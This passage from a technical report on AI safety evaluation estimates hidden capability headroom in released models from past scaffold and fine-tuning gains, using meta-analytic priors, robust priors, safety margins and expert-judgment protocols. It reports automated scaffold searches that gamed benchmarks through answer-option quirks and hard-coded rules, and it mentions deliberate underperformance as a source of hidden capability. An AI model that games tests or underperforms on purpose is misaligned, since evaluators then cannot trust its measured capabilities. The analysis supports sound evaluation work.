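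Three other small models gained nothing measurable from the same procedure. MiniCPM5-2B submitted plans more often (71% of the time, up from 61%), but the extra plans were so poor that its score barely moved, from 0.106 to 0.110. On a set of web-browsing tasks, the scaffold helped the 9B model, but fine-tuning neither replaced that gain nor added to it. Most of the gain came from showing the model its last two web pages instead of one, and fine-tuning can't give a model access to a page that its scaffold leaves out.

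Gains from parts of a single scaffold may overlap too, but *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't clearly show it. The paper used an automated search to improve GPT-5.4's scaffold for Terminal-Bench 2, then added each new part to the original scaffold by itself. Memory added 5.6 points, tools 3.3 and middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3. The paper compares the 11.1 points from the three helpful parts with the full scaffold's gain of 7.3, but the full scaffold also includes the harmful prompt. All four effects add up to 8.8 points, and the remaining 1.5-point shortfall is about one task out of 89, too small to show an overlap.

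On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone reached 63.3%, but the full scaffold reached 53.3%. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score to three parts that all push the model to recheck its work, which uses up its limited number of turns. *Beyond the Model* (2026) describes a similar pattern in software engineering. A full set of scaffold parts raised Qwen3.7-Max from 42.88 to 50.25, more than any single part did but less than the sum of their separate effects. Some parts lowered the score when used alone.

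*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers the closest check on the SaferAI formula, although it concerns the design of models before training. It reports a combined compute-equivalent gain of 7.9 from a set of improvements whose separate gains multiply to 21.7. On a logarithmic scale, the combination kept 67% of the full product, compared with 52% under the SaferAI formula at *M* = 0.6 and 71% at *M* = 0.8. This is one experiment on a small model, and it can't determine *M* for fine-tuning and scaffolds, but it gives no reason to think that 0.6 was too high.

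A clinical agent is a possible exception. In *Asclepius* (2026), combining a scaffold, written skills and extra sub-agents worked better than using any one of them alone. That rules out complete overlap but doesn't show that the gains add up, and only the scaffold's separate effect was statistically significant.

### How much of an automated gain is real

Automated searches for better scaffolds now produce many of the recorded gains, and they resemble what a determined outsider might do after release. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, checked 25 such searches, 21 of which produced statistically significant gains on the tasks used for the search. They gave the original scaffold as much computation as the new one and measured how much of the gain it recovered. They also removed any tricks that exploited the benchmark and measured how much the score fell.

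On average, 54% of the gain came from exploiting the benchmark and 14% from extra computation. In a mathematics test, three search methods found that one odd answer option was correct whenever it appeared. In a simulated household, the search wrote fixed rules that solved every search task for the two smallest models without calling them.

The remaining third is only an upper limit on real improvement. In two software-engineering cases, the whole gain remained after the checks, yet the new scaffold did worse than the original on fresh tasks. Based on the 14% figure, bigger budgets also seem to explain less of these gains than Lifland's team feared for the earlier record, although the share ranged from 49% to 100% in tests of creative answers.

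Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared automated search for a better scaffold with repeated attempts using the original one. They averaged results over three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. When neither search nor selection could use the tasks' tests, the original scaffold scored 68.2% and the searched scaffold 67.4%. Running the original scaffold five times and letting the model choose its best attempt gave 72.3%. When the tests were available, five attempts reached 82.0% and the searched scaffold 69.7%. An attacker who can check each attempt may gain more from repetition than from a better scaffold.

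The same study partly replicates the result from Lin's team. With the Lin team's search method, GPT-5.4 rose by 2.7 points instead of 7.3. Wang's team ran fewer rounds, used a corrected version of the benchmark and switched off a component that gathers ideas from outside sources, so the smaller gain isn't clear evidence against the original result. Long video games were an exception to the general finding, as rewriting the scaffold for each game beat repeatedly refining the answer by 80% on one benchmark and 11% on another.

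### Gains over successive rounds

These searches also show how quickly improvements run out on a fixed model. For Tian's 9B model, the first round produced 0.072 of the 0.085 total gain, and the search rejected all four changes proposed in the last two rounds. The 4B model improved more slowly. Its score rose by 0.048 in the first round, stalled in the fourth and fifth, and rose by 0.039 in the eighth, when the search added a tool that checks plans for missing parts.

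*MemoHarness* (2026) found that scores on a coding benchmark stopped improving almost at once because the model already scored 90%, while scores on a financial-analysis benchmark kept improving until the eighth or ninth round. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), a legal agent's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 55.8% in sudden jumps separated by flat stretches. These jumps are weaker evidence of sudden gains than they look, because the method kept only the best version so far, which produces steps even when scores vary only by chance.

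A plateau doesn't prove that a model can't improve further. Tian and colleagues traced theirs to the search's lack of information about why submitted plans scored badly. Fine-tuning then improved the 4B model further.

Search rounds are also a poor substitute for years of development, because the search by Lin's team took about 32 hours and could only rearrange ideas that its language model already knew or could find. The longer record for mature scaffolds also shows little sign of steady growth, since a year of Claude Code releases made no visible difference to Claude Opus 5. For one fixed model, a curve that rises quickly and then flattens, with an occasional jump when someone invents a new kind of method, fits this evidence better than a steady tenfold gain every year.

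### Ceilings

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested whether better scaffolds let a model solve new tasks or only make it solve the same ones more often. They gave the model up to 128 attempts at each task and counted the tasks it solved at least once. On a test of predicting criminal charges, an optimised scaffold raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 25 points with one attempt per task, but by only 3 points with 64 attempts. With 64 attempts at each of 100 tasks, the model solved 53 using the original scaffold. Using the new one, it solved 7 of the remaining 47 but failed to solve 4 of the original 53.

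A larger model solved more hard questions than a smaller model with optimised scaffolds. On the hard HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% at least once in 128 attempts with its original scaffold and at most 73.2% with the selected optimised scaffolds, while Qwen3-32B solved 78.0% with the original scaffold. A new search that focused on hard questions made successes more frequent but did not raise the 73.2% maximum. These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 questions, so the gap between 73.2% and 78.0% may be only two questions.

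*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports a similar result on a mathematics contest. None of its 23 experiments on gpt-oss-120b, which mostly varied prompts and sampling settings, reliably beat the ordinary setup. That setup averaged 39.3, the best variation scored 41, and a smaller model from the same family scored 31.

An evaluator can look for such a ceiling before release by running each task many times and recording which ones the model ever solves. A better scaffold is most likely to raise the score on those tasks. However, a new scaffold can also make it possible for the model to solve tasks it never solved before, especially when the model is an agent that looks things up. Qwen3-8B failed a HotpotQA question about the producer of the film *Blow Out* in all 128 attempts because its original scaffold searched for the same thing twice. When a new scaffold used the first result to choose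 the second search, the model answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts.

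## Turning the cases into a probability distribution

A developer whose model scored 20% wants to know the chance that the same weights could reach 50%, a log-odds gain of 1.39. Flyvbjerg had data on 172 finished roads, so he could estimate such chances directly from the fraction of past cases that reached a given size. That doesn't work with four past gains, because the method can only give multiples of 25%, and it gives zero if none of the four reached 1.39.

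Before a clinical trial, medical statisticians want to predict how the control group (patients who don't get the new treatment) will fare, but they may have only a few earlier trials to go on. *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* (2010), by Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues, shows how to turn results from those trials into a prior for the next one. The approach is called meta-analytic-predictive because it pools earlier studies (meta-analysis) and then predicts a new one.

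### The hierarchical model

The same model suits past gains from elicitation. For each past case *i*:

observed gain *y*ᵢ = true gain *θ*ᵢ + measurement error, with standard deviation *s*ᵢ

true gain *θ*ᵢ = class mean *μ* + the case's own deviation, with standard deviation *τ*

Measurement error comes from testing on a limited number of tasks, so larger tests reduce it. They don't reduce the spread *τ*, which reflects real differences between AI models, tasks and methods. The statistical model is hierarchical, meaning it has one level for measurements and another for the true values behind them.

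A new model's gain *θ*_new belongs to the same class, so it also varies around *μ* with spread *τ*. Nobody knows *μ* exactly, and the forecast has to include that uncertainty too:

forecast variance = *τ*² + SE(*μ*)²

SE(*μ*) is the standard error of the estimated mean, and it shrinks as cases accumulate. Leaving out the *τ*² term is a common and serious mistake, because an evaluator testing one new model needs the range for a single new case, which is wider than the range for the mean. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) includes an example with 14 psychological studies. The 95% confidence interval for the mean effect runs from 0.19 to 0.53, while the 95% range for the effect in one new study runs from −0.01 to 0.74.

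Higgins and colleagues also advise against using the raw distribution of observed effects as a forecast, because it mixes measurement error with real variation. Reference-class forecasting uses the raw distribution, which is harmless for roads because their final costs are known, but overstates the spread of gains measured on small benchmarks.

The model assumes that the cases are exchangeable, as partial pooling assumes that classes are. This is a judgment about similarity and doesn't require the cases to have been sampled at random.

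The spread also limits how much we can learn from any record of past cases. Neuenschwander's team calculated how many patients in a new trial a prior based on past trials could replace. In one example, 930 patients from 11 similar trials could replace about 90 new ones. In another, 363 patients from four less similar trials could replace about 20. However many past trials there are, this number can't exceed the variance between patients divided by the variance between trials.

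Suppose a known method would raise the invented model's score from 20% to 30%. Testing the old and new methods on *n* tasks each would measure the log-odds gain with a variance of about 11/*n*. If gains vary between cases with a standard deviation of 0.51 (a variance of 0.26), even an unlimited record of past cases would predict this method's gain only as precisely as a trial with 11/0.26 ≈ 42 tasks per method. Testers should therefore try the methods they know and use the prior only for those they can't try.

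### A worked example

The example uses four gains from scaffolds:

| Case | Score | Log-odds gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with METR's tools, prompts and reward model | 30% to 38% | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, SEAL to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold to best public entry | 33% to 62.2% | 1.21 |
| Developers' own scaffolds against METR's defaults, 2026 | No advantage found | 0 |

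The zero is a simplification, since METR measured that comparison in time horizons. Treating all four gains as exact for now, the calculation has four steps:

1. The mean gain is 0.49 and the standard deviation, which estimates *τ*, is 0.51.
2. The standard error of the mean is 0.51/√4 = 0.26.
3. The forecast's standard deviation is √(0.51² + 0.26²) = 0.57.
4. The needed gain of 1.39 is (1.39 − 0.49)/0.57 = 1.58 forecast standard deviations above the mean.

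A normal distribution would put the chance of exceeding that at 6%. But the 0.51 is a rough estimate from four numbers, and the true spread could be much larger. Statisticians usually allow for this with Student's *t* distribution, a bell curve whose tails get heavier as the number of cases falls. With four exactly measured cases, it has three degrees of freedom (the number of cases minus one), and the chance is 11%.

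Higgins and colleagues use one degree of freedom fewer because measurement error obscures their true effects. This gives 13%. They call the adjustment a compromise, while *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes it as ad hoc. At least one widely used software package defaults to the normal distribution. With so few cases, this easily overlooked choice of distribution can double the answer.

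The choice of cases matters far more:

| Cases | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a gain above 1.39 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The four above | 0.49 | 0.51 | 11% |
| Without Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.21 | 2% |
| With GPT-4's post-training, 5% to 30% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 28% |
| With Project Naptime, 5% to 71% | 1.16 | 1.56 | 45% |

Each of the last three rows differs from the first by a single case, and each change can be defended. The two Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores may come from different weights. GPT-4's post-training was a developer upgrade, which belongs in the class only if the question covers people who can do that kind of training, such as thieves with the weights of a base model. Project Naptime replaced a very weak starting point, so it is relevant only to testers whose own starting point might be equally weak.

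Four or five hand-picked cases can serve as an illustration but not as an estimate. Theising called a group of cases a reference class only if it had at least 20 members. With 20 cases and the same mean and standard deviation as these four, the chance would be 5% instead of 11%, so about half of the 11% comes from having only four cases.

### Measurement error and the risk of a spread near zero

The published margins of error imply an *s* of about 0.20 for METR's work on GPT-4. If *s* were 0.20 for all four cases, noise would account for 0.04 of the observed variance of 0.26. The estimate of *τ* would fall from 0.51 to 0.47, and the chance from 11% to 10%.

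Without the Claude 3.5 Sonnet pair, the same correction makes the estimate overconfident. The other three gains are so alike that noise could explain nearly all of their spread, so *τ* falls to 0.08 and the chance to less than 1%. Three cases can't support that much confidence, because they may be close together by coincidence.

Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, using simulated data for which they knew the true effects. When real differences between studies were small, the estimate of *τ* was often exactly zero. Even with 30 studies, one common method then produced a cluster of supposed 95% ranges that covered only about 40% of the true effects.

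A method's coverage can also be right on average even if most of its ranges are too wide or too narrow. In another simulation with five studies, the best method's 95% ranges covered 95% of true effects on average, but about 60% of the ranges covered more than 99%, and a few covered between 20% and 60%. An evaluator builds only one range from one record, and can't tell whether it is too wide or too narrow.

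Both scores in a case usually come from the same tasks, so treating them as independent misstates the error in *s*. Starace resampled the questions thousands of times and used the same resampled set for every scaffold, which preserves the correlation between the scores. The same calculation is possible for any case whose record includes results for each task.

The second is to give *τ* its own prior, so that cases that cluster by chance can't push it to zero. Weber, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools*, suggest a half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, and warn that its width is crucial when there are fewer than five studies.

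Röver and Friede (2026), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, take this to its limit and build a forecast from one case. If nothing else is known about the class mean, then:

forecast variance = *s*² + 2 × average of *τ*²

The factor of 2 is there because the old case and the new one both deviate from the class mean. Applied to METR's GPT-4 gain of 0.36 alone, the method gives these chances of a gain above 1.39:

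| Width of the half-normal prior on *τ* | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 1.0 | 15% |

One case can't show how much cases differ, so the width is an assumption, though an explicit one. The three widths are the ones Röver and Friede compare in a medical example, and nobody has yet established which suits gains from elicitation.

### Other things the example ignores

Some of the four cases are related. Two involve Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, two come from METR, and two use benchmarks from the SWE-bench family. Related cases tend to have similar gains, so they make the estimate of *τ* too low and provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases. If every pair of gains had a correlation of 0.3, the chance would rise from 11% to 16%.

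Collecting more cases doesn't solve this if they come from the same few benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list eight changes of scaffold with the model held fixed, of which three are on versions of Terminal-Bench and three are on SWE-bench Pro or SWE-bench Verified. In one of the other two, cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its score from 80% to 100%. That gain is infinite in log-odds, and a finite estimate would require the number of tasks, which is missing.

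The bell curve also has the wrong shape. It puts a 23% chance on a negative gain, but hidden headroom can't be less than zero, because users who find nothing better can keep the original method. Counting negative gains as zero fixes this without changing the chance of a large gain. A skewed distribution with a long right tail would be more natural, but four cases are too few to determine its shape. Higgins and colleagues mention skewed and heavy-tailed distributions as ways to reduce the influence of outlying studies, but an evaluator should be wary of using them for that purpose, since the outliers are the cases that matter most here.

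A ceiling on the score would instead lower the chance. The formula for projected scores assumes that the model would eventually solve every task if it improved enough. If it could never solve 40 of the developer's 100 hacking tasks, its 20 successes would be a third of the remaining 60, and the threshold of 50 would be five sixths. The required gain would rise from 1.39 to 2.30, and the chance would fall from 11% to about 2.5%.

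Each case also records a single change, mostly between scaffolds that existed at the same time. The developer wants to know the total gain from everything people will find over a stated period, but the example specifies no period and leaves out gains from combining changes. Selection also affects the four numbers and should be corrected for before fitting the model.

### When the past may not apply

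The model can estimate how much gains have varied within the class, but not whether the class is still relevant. A change in how developers train models could make all four cases useless at once.

Trial statisticians worry about the same thing, since a new group of patients may differ from every earlier one. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, dealt with it by mixing in a second, much wider distribution:

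robust prior = (1 − *w*) × prior from past cases + *w* × wide prior

The weight *w* is the probability that the past cases are irrelevant to the new one. If it is 0, the analyst trusts the record completely, and if it is 1, the analyst ignores it.

For the invented model, let the wide prior be a normal distribution with the same mean, 0.49, and a standard deviation of 2. That is broad enough to make a gain like Project Naptime's unusual but not astonishing. It gives a 33% chance of a gain above 1.39. With a 20% weight, the combined chance is:

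0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 33% = 15%

The width of the second distribution matters little at this threshold. A standard deviation of 1 gives 12% and a standard deviation of 3 gives 16%.

The choice of distribution matters much more for extreme gains. A normal forecast from the four cases gives a gain as large as Project Naptime's 3.84 a chance of about two in a billion, even though GPT-4 Turbo had already made one that large. The *t* distribution gives 0.5%, and the robust prior gives 1.3%. Nobody can say whether 1.3% is right, but it is more believable than two in a billion.

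The 20% is a judgment, and a developer who wants to release a model has an incentive to lower it. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, a simulation study, describes the weight as a value that trial statisticians specify in advance. Evaluators could likewise fix *w* before they see the new model's score.

Analysts can also split the wide prior into components with specific causes, such as refusals and deliberate underperformance, and give each a weight. Testers can then lower those weights with evidence, for instance by fine-tuning away the refusals and testing again.

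### Updating on the testers' own progress

The prior doesn't account for how a model's own testing went. Testers learn a lot from their own scores, as METR did when its work improved GPT-4 only a little.

Suppose the developer's testers spend another week on the scaffold and raise the score from 20% to 28%, a log-odds gain of 0.44. The total gain available from their starting point must then be at least 0.44, which rules out the lower part of the prior. Under the robust prior, the total had a 52% chance of exceeding 0.44 and a 15% chance of exceeding 1.39, the gain needed to reach the threshold. The updated chance of reaching the threshold is therefore 15/52, or 29%.

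An easy improvement has nearly doubled the estimate, because it shows that the first test missed some of the model's capability. This calculation is valid only if the past cases started from about the same standard of elicitation as the testers' first test. If they started from the standard the testers have now reached, the record of past gains does not include gains like the testers' 0.44.

What happens next can move the estimate either way. Bayes' rule gives the update in terms of odds:

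new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the threshold is within reach / chance if it isn't)

Both chances have to be estimated, and the figures here are invented. Suppose three further rounds of work bring no improvement in 80% of tests where the threshold is out of reach, and in 40% of tests where it is within reach. The second figure is high because testers, like automated searches, can stall when further improvement is still possible.

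| Evidence | Chance that the model can reach 50% |
| --- | --- |
| Robust prior, score of 20% | 15% |
| First extra week raises the score to 28% | 29% |
| Three more rounds bring no improvement | 17% |
| Three more rounds keep bringing improvement | 55% |

Three failed rounds undo most of the increase but don't bring the chance below where it began. Continued gains are more informative than a plateau because they are rare in a model with little left to find. They triple the odds, while a plateau halves them.

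Researchers could replace the invented figures with measured ones if the record of past cases also noted whether the original testers were still making progress when they stopped. Among models that later gained a lot, the share whose testers had reached a plateau would replace the 40%.

Rounds by one team aren't independent evidence, because the same people with the same tools tend to miss the same things. A fourth failed round by that team should count for much less than a failed attempt by outsiders. A plateau is also not evidence about methods that don't exist yet. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it should keep a separate distribution for gains from new methods and barely change it when its own testers fail.

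Updating can also show that the past cases don't apply. Suppose the testers had repaired a broken scaffold and raised the model's score from 2% to 20%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. The prior from past cases gives only a 2% chance of a total gain that large, while the wide prior gives 16%. If the two priors start with weights of 80% and 20%, the wide prior ends up with two thirds of the probability. Weber and colleagues describe this as the purpose of the robust version, which reacts faster when new data conflict with the record. The developer's forecast then depends mainly on the wide prior and hardly at all on the four past cases.

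### From a quantile to a safety margin

A developer's rule needs a cut-off and not a whole distribution. Flyvbjerg's uplift rule supplies one, with the 1 − *α* quantile of the prior as the margin *m*. The model passes if:

log-odds of its score + *m* < log-odds of the threshold

With the alarm threshold at 50%, the example gives these margins:

| Accepted risk | Margin, four cases alone | Highest passing score | Margin, robust prior | Highest passing score |
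| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.05 | 26% | 1.17 | 24% |
| 10% | 1.42 | 19% | 1.74 | 15% |
| 5% | 1.83 | 14% | 2.43 | 8% |

The invented model, which scores 20%, passes only if the developer accepts a 20% risk. The wide component hardly affects the margin at that risk level, but at a 5% risk it lowers the highest passing score from 14% to 8%. The result for a cautious developer therefore depends most on the part of the prior with the least evidence.

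A margin in log-odds also adapts to the threshold, unlike a fixed number of percentage points. At a 10% accepted risk, the margin of 1.42 puts the highest passing score 31 points below a threshold of 50%, but only 14 points below a threshold of 20%, at about 6%. Subtracting 31 points from the 20% threshold would leave no passing score.

Such a quantile is one way to set the safety margin that the European Commission's code requires, and it lets a regulator ask separately about the cases, the spread, the weight *w* and the accepted risk.

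Adding the GPT-4 post-training case to the other four raises the margin at 10% risk from 1.42 to 2.23, even without the wide component, and lowers the highest passing score from 19% to 10%. The developer should recompute the margin after updating on its own testing, and can use the same distribution to judge whether another week of elicitation is worthwhile.

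## Using expert judgment where data are thin

At a 5% accepted risk, the developer's safety margin depends mostly on the wide component of the robust prior, and no past case determined that component's width or weight. Past cases provide little evidence about four parts of the prior: dangerous domains without public tests, gains kept private, methods not yet invented, and transfer from benchmarks to real tasks. Transfer matters because the record shows benchmark gains, but the developer worries about what a model can do in real networks and laboratories.

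Leaving out the parts of an estimate that have little data amounts to setting them to zero, so someone has to supply numbers for them. Lifland and colleagues supplied many of theirs by hand, using expert judgment without testing the experts. Structured expert judgment is a formal procedure for collecting, testing and combining experts' probability estimates.

### Cooke's classical model

Analysts of volcanoes, ice sheets and nuclear accidents also need probabilities for events with few precedents. Many use the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. Experts answer target questions, whose answers the analyst needs, and seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low value they think the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and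 a high value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

These three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, compares those expected shares *p*ₖ with the observed shares *s*ₖ over *N* seed questions:

statistic = 2*N* × sum of *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

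The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. Cooke approximates this probability using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the answers fit the expert's probabilities better.

Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions about later gains and tends to guess too low:

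| Where the true answer fell | Expected share | Answers out of 10 | *s* ln(*s* / *p*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 5% and the median | 0.45 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Between the median and 95% | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 4 | 0.832 |

The last column adds up to 0.622, and multiplying by 20 gives 12.45. The calibration score is 0.006. It is this low almost entirely because four answers were above the 95% quantile, which would happen to a calibrated expert about once in a thousand such tests.

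An expert could achieve good calibration with uselessly wide ranges, so the model also measures how concentrated the estimates are:

information = average over questions of the sum of *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ)

Here *r*ₖ is the share of the question's whole range that bin *k* covers. The range includes every expert's quantiles and the true answer, plus a margin at each end that the analyst chooses. The expert's weight is then:

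weight = calibration × information if calibration is at least *α*, and 0 otherwise

The pooled forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Analysts choose the cut-off *α* that maximizes the pooled forecast's calibration score multiplied by its information score on the seed questions.

Suppose the expert who guessed low gave narrow ranges and has an information score of 1.5. A colleague gave wider ranges and has an information score of 0.5. The colleague had one, four, four and one answers in the four bins, for a calibration score of 0.83. Their weights are 0.009 and 0.415, so the first expert gets 2% of the total, or nothing if *α* is above 0.006. Calibration affects the weights more than information does because it can vary by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information varies much less.

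### Performance weights or equal weights

Testing experts is clearly worthwhile. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in the 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and early 2015. Using the test results to weight the experts is more contentious, since an analyst could simply average all their estimates.

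Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when they scored both on the seed questions used to set the performance weights. Because that comparison favours performance weights, they also set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored both methods on the rest, averaging over every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times.

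Earlier tests left out one seed question at a time and reached mixed results. The decision analyst Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which was not significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two experts have equal weights and the pooled chance of heads is 50%. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the pooled chance of the missing tail is only 32%. Leaving out a head likewise gives the missing head a 32% chance, so the pool does badly whichever toss is left out.

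This reply is convincing about the coin, but another objection remains. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that an earlier comparison by Cooke and Goossens scored the pools with the same formula that set the weights, which may favour Cooke's method. Colson and Cooke's test uses new questions but the same formula. However, they cite one result that uses a different measure, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74% of 75 million test predictions.

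An evaluator setting a safety margin should give more weight to the separate scores for calibration and informativeness than to the combined score. On new questions, performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as equal-weighted ones but less well calibrated. Narrower ranges are helpful when overestimates and underestimates do similar harm. When a missed capability would do far more harm than an unnecessary delay, a range that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide. Equal weights are a reasonable default for the upper quantiles, perhaps after removing experts who did very badly on the seed questions. The seed questions are needed either way, because they also show whether the whole panel is biased.

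Equal weighting should average the experts' probabilities, not their quantiles. Suppose two experts give normal distributions for a log-odds gain, one with a mean and standard deviation of 0.3 and the other with a mean and standard deviation of 1. Averaging their probabilities gives a 1.1% chance of a gain above 3, while averaging their quantiles gives 0.015%. In Colson and Cooke's data, pools made by averaging quantiles failed a 5% test of statistical accuracy in 18 of the 33 studies.

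### Letting the experts talk

The classical model needs no discussion among the experts. Other protocols use it to bring out evidence that only one person has:

| Protocol | Contact between experts | Source of the final distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi | Anonymous estimates over several rounds, with feedback after each | The answers in the last round |
| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Private estimates, then discussion, then private revisions | A mathematical average of the revisions |
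| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | Private estimates, then a meeting with a facilitator | A distribution that the group agrees on |

In the SHELF protocol, experts can keep their own views, because the facilitator can ask them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, ran SHELF, the classical model and equal weighting with experts planning a trial of a test for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. The study covered one panel on one topic, so it doesn't show which protocol is better in general.

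Anonymity matters when estimating unpublished capability gains, because an employee who knows about an unpublished scaffold may be willing to raise an estimate but not to explain why in front of competitors. IDEA or Delphi works better here than a meeting that has to end in agreement. IDEA also collects final estimates privately, so the analyst can score each expert's accuracy on seed questions.

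### Seed questions about headroom

A useful seed question gives a past model, its score at release and the test conditions, then asks for the best later score. For example, the analyst might ask, "This model solved 33% of the tasks with a simple scaffold and 2 million tokens per attempt. What was the highest score anyone got from the same weights within 12 months, using at most ten times as many tokens?" The analyst then converts the expert's three quantiles for that score into log-odds gains.

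Questions put to experts have to specify the model weights, budget, period and number of attempts exactly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that rephrasing a question can shift experts' estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of advanced AI stays the same. They also conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration.

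Famous cases such as Project Naptime make poor seed questions, because anyone qualified to sit on the panel has probably read about them and would recall the result instead of estimating it. Williams and colleagues cite advice to prefer questions about results that don't exist yet. Evaluators could retest open-weight models with current methods and withhold the results until the panel has answered.

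Recorded best scores are only lower bounds, so an expert who predicted a large gain could be scored lower for a forecast that later comes true. Seed questions with a fixed closing date avoid this, provided the target questions use the same period.

Williams and colleagues report differing advice on how many seed questions to use. Clemen thought that the classical model probably needs more than ten. Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, far more than any panel will give. Ten seed questions are especially weak at testing the upper quantile. If 15% of true answers exceed an expert's supposed 95% quantiles, there is still a 54% chance that at most one of ten will, which would look normal.

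### How experts have done on AI progress

The largest older test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened:

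| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than the other group. Both also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general caution about technology can't explain the error on AI. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but didn't beat that algorithm. An evaluator should therefore show the panel a trend or a reference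 class before asking for estimates.

A later group forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI and many expecting it to advance very fast. The last two columns convert their forecasts into log-odds gains.

| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
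| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.11 | 2.14 |

Some people's forecast gains are overstated for two benchmarks, because OpenAI's o3 had already raised the starting scores by the time they answered. On Cybench, the median forecast gain was about half the actual gain. Judging from the few dozen written explanations, some forecasters ignored the existing trend, and others expected developers to avoid reporting high hacking scores. The group also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. The errors were largest in these two domains, where an evaluator would most need a panel.

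AI progress in 2026 has also been faster than panels expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on April 20, when the longest software task that a model could complete with 80% reliability took skilled people about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

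A good track record does not guarantee accurate forecasts. The researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, but she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that, a month after making her forecasts for 2026, she already found those on software engineering much too conservative.

All of these questions concern the best model available on a given date, so the answers include gains from training new models. The questions therefore test whether experts anticipate AI progress in general, and are only indirect evidence of how well a panel would forecast one model's headroom.

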